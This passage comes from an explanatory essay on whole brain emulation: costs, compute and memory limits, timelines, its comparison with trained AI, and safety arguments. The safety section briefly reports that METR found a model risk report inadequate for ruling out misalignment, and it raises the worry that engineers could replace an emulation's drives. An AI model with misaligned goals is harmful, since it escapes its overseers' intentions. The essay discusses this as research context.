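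The main uncertainty is how many kinds of molecule a scan has to include. Schons acknowledges that modellers might need hundreds to predict a neuron's activity. Imaging 200 proteins at four per pass would take 50 passes, which would raise the 16,000 microscope-years to 800,000 and eliminate expansion microscopy's speed advantage.

A frozen copy needs nothing more, but a copy that learns also needs plasticity rules. One way to measure these would be to grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a chosen pattern, preserve them after a set time and see how their synapses have changed. Preservation kills the cells, so each one gives a single measurement. If a measurement costs $30 to $100 in materials and microscope time, which is a rough guess, the bill depends almost entirely on how many the modellers need:

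| Measurements | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1 million | $30 million to $100 million |
| 10 million | $300 million to $1 billion |
| 100 million | $3 billion to $10 billion |

A million might be enough if researchers can study each type of neuron separately. If the plasticity rules also depend on hormones, neighbouring cells and past activity, even 100 million might be too few. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and extra money can't eliminate that wait. But researchers might need to do most of the work only once, since the rules are probably similar from person to person.

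### Running the copy

Several groups have already run models with roughly as many neurons as a human brain. The largest, from Fudan University in Shanghai, simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips that also run most AI. Simulating one second of brain activity took between 65 and 119 seconds. The model was not a copy of any particular person's brain. Its wiring came from brain scans far too coarse to show single cells, and it had about 560 synapses per neuron, well below the number in a real brain.

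The 2008 roadmap's estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues narrow this down by working out the requirements of two designs. The simpler one uses the same kind of neuron as Shiu's fly model. The more complex one divides each neuron into five connected parts and lets synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. Neither includes long-term plasticity, so both are frozen models.

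They conclude that one modern GPU could run a fly brain of either design, that a mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster, and that the more complex human model would need a cluster comparable to xAI's Colossus, which began with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest neurons would need 20,000 GPUs.

Nearly all the work is in the synapses. The more complex design updates each one 10,000 times a second, at about eight operations per update:

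170 × 10¹² synapses × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The neurons add only about 2 percent. An H100 can do about 67 trillion general-purpose operations a second, so the arithmetic would occupy about 200,000 of them. (AI companies quote much higher speeds, but the chips reach those only on dense tables of numbers, and a brain's connections are sparse.)

### Why memory is the limit

A GPU has to fetch a synapse's data from memory before it can update the synapse. Reading 16 bytes per synapse 10,000 times a second would come to 27 million terabytes a second for the whole brain. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so the simulation would need about 9 million chips, most of which would spend their time waiting for data.

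Most of those updates are unnecessary. Human neurons often fire only a few times a second or less, and synapses change predictably between spikes. A program can therefore leave a synapse alone until a spike arrives, then calculate all the changes since the previous spike in a single step. If neurons fire once a second on average and each step takes 100 operations, the total falls to about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which about 5,000 H100s can perform.

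If each synapse needs 20 bytes to record its strength, its recent use, the neuron it connects to and some information for long-term learning, the total is 3.4 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding it all would take about 40,000 chips, and most of their processing power would go unused. Deleting the weakest half of the synapses would reduce this to about 20,000 chips, and deleting three quarters to about 10,000, but no one has tested whether a detailed brain model would still work afterward. Deleting weak synapses might also remove memories the copy is supposed to keep, since a weakened synapse may be exactly where a memory is stored, as seems to be the case in flies.

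| Model of a human brain | GPUs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan's model, with reduced wiring | 14,000, at 1/65 to 1/119 of real speed | Measured |
| Simplest neurons, full size | 20,000 | Schons's estimate |
| Complex design, every synapse updated constantly | 9 million | Calculated from memory speed |
| Complex design, synapses updated only after spikes | 10,000 to 40,000 | Calculated from memory size |

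At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the last design would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or roughly $175 million to $700 million a year. The estimate assumes that messages between chips don't slow the model down, but those messages were the main reason Fudan's model ran so slowly. Faster chips alone won't solve this, because processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold.

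Even so, existing computers can already store a model of this size. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. Chips designed to imitate neurons could eventually be more efficient, but the largest such system Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Intel's Hala Point, has 128 billion synapses. Matching the number in a human brain would take more than 1,300 of these systems.

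Joe Carlsmith, who studied the question for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020, reached a far lower central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second. About 15 H100s could do that much arithmetic. The two estimates could both be right, because his covers the computing needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method, whereas an emulation has to reproduce the brain's own method, synapse by synapse. The lower estimate doesn't apply to copying a particular person unless the copy can be simplified without losing what the person knew.

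### When it might happen

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) shows the cost of mapping one neuron falling from about $16,000 for the first worm towards $1 by 2030. The most recent projects, in small animals, cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion, or $86 billion at $1 per neuron. Schons estimates about $100 billion for the first human map by multiplying the cost of a mouse map by 1,000.

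Schons estimates that an accurate emulation of a fly-sized brain will take three to eight years, as does the Allen Institute. If that succeeds, the first convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says that the costs could be ten times as high. The mouse could also take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would delay a human emulation to as late as the 2090s. Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave a median date of 2125 for an even chance of a human emulation.

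The budget for emulating a human brain is less than the $100 billion Schons expects the first connectome alone to cost, so it makes sense only if scanning becomes much cheaper before anyone begins. The dates also depend on software taking over nearly all the proofreading, on researchers learning to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and on far more investment in a field with fewer than 500 dedicated people. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because many of the steps are physical and must happen in sequence, at speeds set by chemistry.

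These dates are for a generic human brain. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals and treats copying one person's memories and personality as a further, more speculative step.

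## Whether copying a brain is an easier route to advanced AI than building one

Schons's budget for the first human emulation is tens of billions of dollars, which would be a modest price for a machine that could do any intellectual work a person can. Some early supporters thought emulation might be the easiest way to get such a machine, because engineers could copy intelligence without first understanding how it works.

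### The case for copying

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw a clear advantage in emulating a brain over building AI from scratch. Engineers would know what they had to scan and simulate, so they could measure how far they still had to go, which AI researchers could not do. The engineers also wouldn't need a theory of how the brain thinks. For example, if the brain uses synchronised rhythms to bind separate features into one concept, and those rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, an accurate simulation will produce them even if its programmers don't know about them.

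The economist Robin Hanson makes the same case by analogy with old software. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of brain emulations, he describes two ways to get an old program onto a new computer. Programmers can study the program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same. Or they can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and then move the program across without understanding it, and Hanson says "it'll just work."

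In an interview with the science writer John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson said that emulating a brain would require cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and models of how every kind of brain cell processes signals. He thought all of these would probably exist within about a century. Horgan asked how engineers could emulate something that scientists can't explain. Hanson replied that scientists only partly understand many other organs too, and that engineers have already built working replacements for some of them.

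### The software has to come too

A company that wants to keep using a payroll program from 1985 needs both an emulator and the disk that holds the program and the employees' records. Without the disk, the company can't run its payroll, even if the emulator works perfectly.

In a brain, the wiring that all people share corresponds roughly to the old computer, and what one person has learned to the contents of the disk. Hanson's argument therefore depends on the storage and copying claims. If the learned synaptic strengths aren't copied, the engineers get an untaught brain and have to teach it from scratch.

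An upbringing would be slow and expensive. Suppose the emulation needs 20,000 chips, each rented for $2 an hour, and runs at the speed of a living brain. The first 20 years would cost

20 years × 8,766 hours × $40,000 ≈ $7 billion

Raising an emulated brain to adulthood at five times the speed of a living brain would take four years and cost $1.4 billion. The makers would have to pay only once, because they could copy the resulting adult. But they would need a virtual body, something like a family, and accurate plasticity rules.

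In a 2013 comment on Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?*, a reader suggested that engineers might have to copy a simpler, embryo-like brain and let it learn as a child does. The reader saw no reason to expect the copy to learn faster than a child, since it is hard to speed up a machine without knowing how it works.

### Copying without understanding

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees with Hanson that the first step is to map a human brain. But he doubts that anyone could get a model built from the map to work without finding out what its parts are for.

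One of his examples is the release of breast milk. While a baby suckles, certain neurons in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which makes the breast release milk. Although physiologists knew exactly what they had to explain and these neurons are unusually easy to study, Gareth Leng's group and others took decades to build a model in which the bursts emerged from the properties of individual cells. In their 2008 model, the neurons release oxytocin and another chemical from their dendrites, the branches that in the textbook account only receive signals. The chemicals spread through the surrounding fluid to other cells.

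A modeller who began with a standard wiring diagram would treat the dendrites as inputs and leave out signals that don't cross a synapse, so the simulated neurons would probably never burst together. If the modeller didn't already know about the bursts, nothing would show that they were missing. By contrast, an engineer who wanted only the function could write a rule that releases a pulse every few minutes during suckling.

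In his second example, an animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later learns to avoid that food. It doesn't learn this if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum reported a likely mechanism in 2015. In the insular cortex, a region involved in taste, a new flavour starts two molecular processes after 15 to 30 minutes. One ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. While they last, they presumably let a signal of sickness change the synapses.

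This could easily mislead someone measuring plasticity rules. Suppose a researcher tests 100 of these neurons, half of them from animals that tried a new food five hours earlier. A sickness signal changes the synapses of those 50 by 20 percent and has no effect on the others. If the researcher's records go back only a few seconds, the two groups look the same. The researcher would conclude that this type of neuron changes by 10 percent on average, although no cell in the sample changed by that amount. Few people would mind if an upload lacked taste aversion, but Byrnes suspects that ordinary thinking has similar delays. For instance, it seems easier to use an idea one thought about three hours ago than one from last week.

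Hanson could answer that these are facts about particular types of cell, and that his plan already includes a model of each type. He and Byrnes would then disagree about how many such surprises there are. Emulation looks easy if a brain consists of a few standard kinds of part arranged in many ways. Byrnes thinks there may be about as many odd parts as there are functions for them to serve. In that case, describing every part would be at least as much work as finding out what each circuit does, and the descriptions would be harder to check.

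The fly models partly support Hanson. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same settings and still predicted which cells would respond to sugar, without a theory of the fly's whole brain. But they knew what feeding looks like, so they could tell when the model was right. Some of the model's failures involved the kind of chemical signalling that Byrnes has in mind. Byrnes's examples are a much stronger objection to a copy that has to learn than to a frozen one.

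Byrnes expects brain-like AI to arrive before uploads. He reasons that someone who understood how the cortex learns could write a program that learned the same way, using ordinary software for any missing pieces, without scanning a brain. Running a particular person would also require that person's scan and a way to translate their memories into the program's format. If uploads somehow came first, he would expect brain-like AI to follow within a couple of years at most. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded part of this in 2008, writing that a high-level understanding of the brain could probably produce AI, and that some of the reasons for emulation would then vanish.

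### A philosopher's objection

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues against the same shortcut in *Everything and More* (2022). A wiring diagram leaves out dopamine, serotonin and many other chemicals that alter how neurons work. In *C. elegans*, such chemicals act on every neuron and synapse. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. A drug can make a person sleepy, calm or delirious, probably without changing any connections. Since calm is a psychological state, a person's wiring doesn't fully determine their psychology.

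Mandelbaum thinks this leaves supporters of emulation with two unattractive options, but doesn't say which is true. They can accept that the parts that matter are smaller than neurons, perhaps as small as molecules. A copy would then need far more data and biological knowledge, which removes the main reason for preferring emulation to other routes. Or they can accept a biological theory of consciousness, such as Ned Block's, on which a machine can be conscious only if it has the right biology.

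Mandelbaum argues that the biological theory would matter for AI as well as for people who hope to live on as uploads. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If an upload had no feelings, it might want nothing and so do nothing, and on some theories a being without desires can't have beliefs either. A billion such uploads would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control.

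This argument is weaker than the one about chemistry, because Mandelbaum grants for the sake of argument that mental events are physical events and that a computer can compute whatever neurons do. An accurate emulation of an accountant would then send the same commands to its virtual fingers as the accountant's brain would have sent, and the accounts would get done whether or not the emulation felt anything. A model that left out dopamine might do nothing, but that would be because it lacked one of the causes of action, which better scanning and modelling could in principle supply.

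Mandelbaum also cites Sandberg's 2014 estimate of an even chance of whole brain emulation by 2064. That is about 60 years earlier than the median answer from the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024.

### Four possibilities

How useful copying would be depends on what a running copy turns out to need.

| If it turns out that | Copying would yield | Compared with training a model |
|---|---|---|
| A static map of wiring and synapse sizes is enough | An educated adult from one scan | No training, but a scan that might cost $100 billion and very high running costs |
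| A copy also needs many kinds of molecule | The same adult, after more imaging and years of research on what the molecules do | Slower, and the research might improve trained models first |
| A copy also needs recordings of the person's brain activity | Copies of small animals, and at best a rough likeness of a person | Much the same process, since engineers would be training a model on the recordings |
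| Nobody can move learned knowledge out of a brain | An untaught brain that learns as people do | A rival learning method that still needs an education |

Only the first possibility gives engineers the simplest version of what Hanson's comparison promises. Hanson asks for scans with chemical detail, so his plan fits the second, where Byrnes's objection is strongest. Nobody has yet copied a learned memory, even from a fly, so the evidence can't show which of the four possibilities is right. The answer could also differ between kinds of knowledge. A map might be enough for a simple association, while a person's way of solving problems might also depend on slow chemistry.

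The last possibility, an untaught copy, is the least attractive to someone who wants to be uploaded, but it could still interest an AI company. A child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs. If an untaught copy could do the same, engineers would want its learning method and have no reason to keep the rest of the brain.

### Between copying and building

Gwern's *WBE and DRL*, first written in 2018, argues that engineers need not choose between copying a brain and building AI from scratch, because they could use recordings from people as extra training data. For example, a program learning to drive has to discover which parts of a scene matter, and records of where human drivers look would give it a head start. Similarly, the electrical activity of a listener's brain could supplement the sound itself as a description of a piece of music.

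Gwern also proposed a way to learn what many brains have in common. Researchers show a set of pictures to one person and record the brain's response, then adjust a neural network slightly so that its activity is more like the recording. They repeat this with other people. The network may come to process pictures in a more human way and need fewer examples to learn something new, though it never becomes a copy of anyone's brain. Gwern acknowledged that the networks trained this way so far weren't necessarily the best at any task, because engineers could usually do better by collecting more ordinary data. But he thought that training a network to imitate brains could produce human-level AI long before anyone emulated a brain.

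Stanford University is about to try something similar on a much larger scale. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), its Digital Brain Project plans to record about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, then train an AI model on the data. One of the methods, functional MRI, measures blood flow and oxygen, so it can't show single neurons or synapses. The model might learn to predict how a typical brain responds to a film, but it couldn't contain a participant's memory of a childhood holiday unless that memory affected the recordings.

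A more ambitious proposal came from a workshop group that included Gwern. Cameras and sensors would record laboratory mice, and a network would learn to control a virtual mouse that behaved the same way. A second network would learn to predict the first one's weights from brain scans. If this worked, researchers could go from a scan to a working model without a theory of how the neurons work. But behaviour reveals little about knowledge that an animal hasn't used. A mouse may remember a route that it never takes while it is being recorded, and only the scan could provide information about that memory.

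Some researchers hope to use such methods to make AI safer. *NeuroAI for AI safety*, by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, evaluates seven proposals for this. The proposals that RealKM (2026) lists include fine-tuning AI systems on brain data, training models of the senses on neural recordings to find out why human perception is so hard to fool, and building detailed biological simulations. Such simulations are close to emulation, so the paper treats copying as one end of a range.

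Other people want to borrow design principles from the brain. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) suggests that AI could use less energy if its units computed only when something changed, as neurons do, and that chemical signals like the brain's could help it learn on several timescales. In June 2026 a start-up called Flourish raised $500 million to look for such principles, with about a fifth of the money coming from Jeff Bezos (SiliconANGLE, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, 2026). Flourish is equipping a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and will study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be a basic unit of the cortex. It wants to build AI that uses less than a tenth of the power of current systems and keeps learning after its release. The $500 million is many times what the world spends on brain emulation in a year, which is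 probably in the low tens of millions of dollars.

### What AI can do without a copied brain

By December 2026, AI built from scratch was doing work that few people can do. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that in September OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. In October Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. Such proofs have usually taken experts years.

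Brain emulation has nothing comparable. Its best-known product of the year, Eon's virtual fly, can't form a memory (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026).

This settles which route would produce highly capable AI first. It also undermines the assumption that made copying look like a shortcut, which was that programmers would have to understand an AI in order to write it. Sandberg, Bostrom and Hanson compared emulation with AI of that kind, but engineers don't write the knowledge in a modern AI model. They choose a network and a training method, and training adjusts the network's weights until it performs well, often in ways the engineers can't explain. Training therefore has the advantage that Hanson claimed for emulation, and it doesn't require a scan.

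Much of the knowledge in these language models came from human brains through writing. People wrote down what they had learned, and networks learned to predict the text. This is close to what Hinton calls distillation, with billions of people as teachers. It captures any one person poorly, because people leave most of their knowledge unwritten, but it has produced machines with broad knowledge without anyone having to read synapses.

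Byrnes was right that AI would arrive before uploads, but the leading models so far have not come from reverse-engineering the cortex, the route he described. He also expected language models to level off before they could radically transform the world, and the results of 2026 make that harder to believe.

AI's success doesn't show that emulation is impossible or that a connectome lacks an animal's memories. Engineers could also still learn from the brain, since people learn from less data than AI systems do and use less power.

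AI could also make emulation easier, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggested. According to a 2026 memo on whether emulations could help with AI safety, even if AI did all the tracing and analysis, the physical work on the tissue would still take time, and researchers would want to test the whole process on mice first. The memo's very optimistic estimate is that a human emulation would arrive about six months after superintelligent AI, though its author thinks more than a year is likelier. On that schedule, advanced AI would come first and make emulation possible.

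### The price of an emulated worker

Even if emulations existed, they would have to compete with AI for work. The same memo puts the price of running one at $40,000 an hour, the rate assumed above for an upbringing, and its top speed at about five times that of a living brain. Going much faster would be difficult because the chips must all finish each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time before any can start the next. At ten times real speed, they would have 10 microseconds for each step, and the neuron calculations alone would take about 11.

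An hour of emulated work would therefore cost between $8,000 and $40,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the person it was copied from. The cost gap between emulation and AI is far larger. AI companies price their output in tokens, which are pieces of words, and a 2,000-word report is about 3,000 tokens. The table assumes the report takes a person three hours.

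| Who writes the report | Cost |
|---|---|
| An AI model, at $10 to $30 per million tokens | 3 to 9 cents |
| A professional, at $200 an hour | $600 |
| An emulation of the professional | $24,000 to $120,000 |

These figures somewhat understate the AI's cost, because a model may generate several drafts or a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more tokens. But it could use 1,000 times as many and still cost less than the professional. The emulation's price also excludes the cost of scanning the brain.

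The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, if each copy needs 8 to 16 chips. If future models need 100 chips each, the same 20,000 could still run 200 copies. The memo projects that the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million of these chips at the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations if they were used for nothing else.

Emulations might become much cheaper if engineers could simplify them. Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks corresponds to about 15 chips, which would cost $30 an hour. At that price, an emulated professional would cost less than the human original. One way to simplify an emulation would be to train an ordinary neural network to imitate it. The memo's author thinks this might work for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour but is much less confident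 about months or years, over which beliefs and memories change. To collect the training data, engineers might have to run the emulation through years of experience, which raises the question of what they would owe the person living through it.

Cheaper chips wouldn't make brain emulations competitive with AI, because AI would run on them too. The brain evolved to control a body and had to grow from living cells, so it is unlikely to be the most efficient design for office work. An employer would have reason to pay for an emulation only if the job needed a human mind or the mind of a particular person.

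### A machine with human values

The remaining argument for copying is about safety. Engineers still struggle to match AI systems' goals to people's, a problem called alignment. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from its own models and found it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An emulation of a decent person might avoid the problem, since it would start with that person's values. Hanson told Horgan that emulations would have mostly the same range of desires as people, inherited from evolution.

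Byrnes would prefer that engineers copy a brain without understanding it, although he doesn't think this will work. If they had a file that perfectly simulated a kind and intelligent adult, and that stopped working if anyone changed it, they could run many copies and give them plenty of time to work out how to build safe AI. A copy that engineers understood would be more dangerous, because they could also alter it. Someone might give it ten times as many neurons in the cortex, or replace its natural drives with a wish to raise a company's share price. Byrnes expects people would try such changes if the methods became public.

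The 2026 memo raises doubts about even a perfect copy. An emulated person would wake up in circumstances no human has faced, perhaps with great power and thousands of duplicates, and nobody knows whether a decent person would stay decent. An imperfect copy might be worse, since slightly wrong settings could make it behave as if drunk or insane. Making a person much more intelligent would change them far more than any drug does. Engineers can also inspect and retrain an AI model more freely than they could a copied person.

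A more modest proposal is to study an emulation as a working example of human values, without putting it in charge of anything. Researchers can already learn what people value by interviewing them, and language models have learned a great deal about human values from text. But a system can know what people value without caring about it, and an emulation might help show how caring works.

Researchers may not need to emulate a whole brain to give AI human-like social instincts. Byrnes thinks the brain has two kinds of machinery. The cortex and some other regions run general learning methods, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits that produce hunger, fear and, he believes, the drives behind compassion. He wants scientists to understand these circuits before the learning methods, because otherwise engineers could build a powerful brain-like AI without knowing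 how to make it kind.

For this reason Byrnes favours mapping brains even though he expects uploading to fail. A map of the hypothalamus would show the specialised circuits directly, whereas a map of the cortex mostly records what its owner has learned and reveals the learning method only indirectly. Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne also argue for brain mapping in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They say complete maps would help medicine too, because conditions such as autism and schizophrenia may involve subtle differences in long-range wiring. Payne spoke on connectomics and AI safety at the Foresight Institute's 2024 *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*.

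### Whether the research adds to the danger

A 2026 essay argues the opposite, that research on whole brain emulation is likely to do net harm. It agrees that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that any project would have accurate models of parts of a brain long before it had a whole one. One such part might be a model neuron that changes over days as a real neuron does. An AI company could use that part to build a more capable system, and there would be no reason to expect that system to share the rest of a human's character.

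The essay's strongest point is that no team will measure everything, so it will probably use machine learning to fill the gaps, and it is much easier to train a substitute that makes the model more capable than one that makes it more human. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds, then drift as its artificial learning rules took over. A frozen copy would not give away the brain's learning methods, but the author thinks it would be about as useful as a current language model. A single secret project could in theory hold back its discoveries until it had a complete emulation, but it would have to keep a huge research programme's work secret for many years.

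The 2026 memo implies that the danger is small. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress in AI. The expected benefit is small too. The same money would bring a human emulation forward by about nine days, which would matter only if governments had paused AI development and the pause was about to collapse. These numbers come from multiplying rough guesses together, so they are more useful for judging the size of the effects than for judging whether the benefit outweighs the danger.

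According to the essay, few ideas have passed from brain research to AI so far because neuroscientists still understand so little about the brain. If so, the past is a poor guide to what would happen when an emulation project came close to success. Rapid progress in AI weakens both this argument and the case for emulation, because companies that already have very capable systems would gain less from copying part of a brain. They might still gain something their systems lack, such as a way to learn continuously from a few examples.

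The risk therefore depends on which parts of the brain researchers study. A wiring map of the hypothalamus would probably help safety researchers more than it would help anyone build a stronger learner. Detailed plasticity rules for the cortex would do the reverse, but an upload that learns needs them. According to Byrnes, nearly all neuroscientists who are good at algorithms study the brain's learning systems and pay little attention to the circuits behind its drives. Flourish's plan to study cortical columns will add several hundred million dollars to research on the learning systems.
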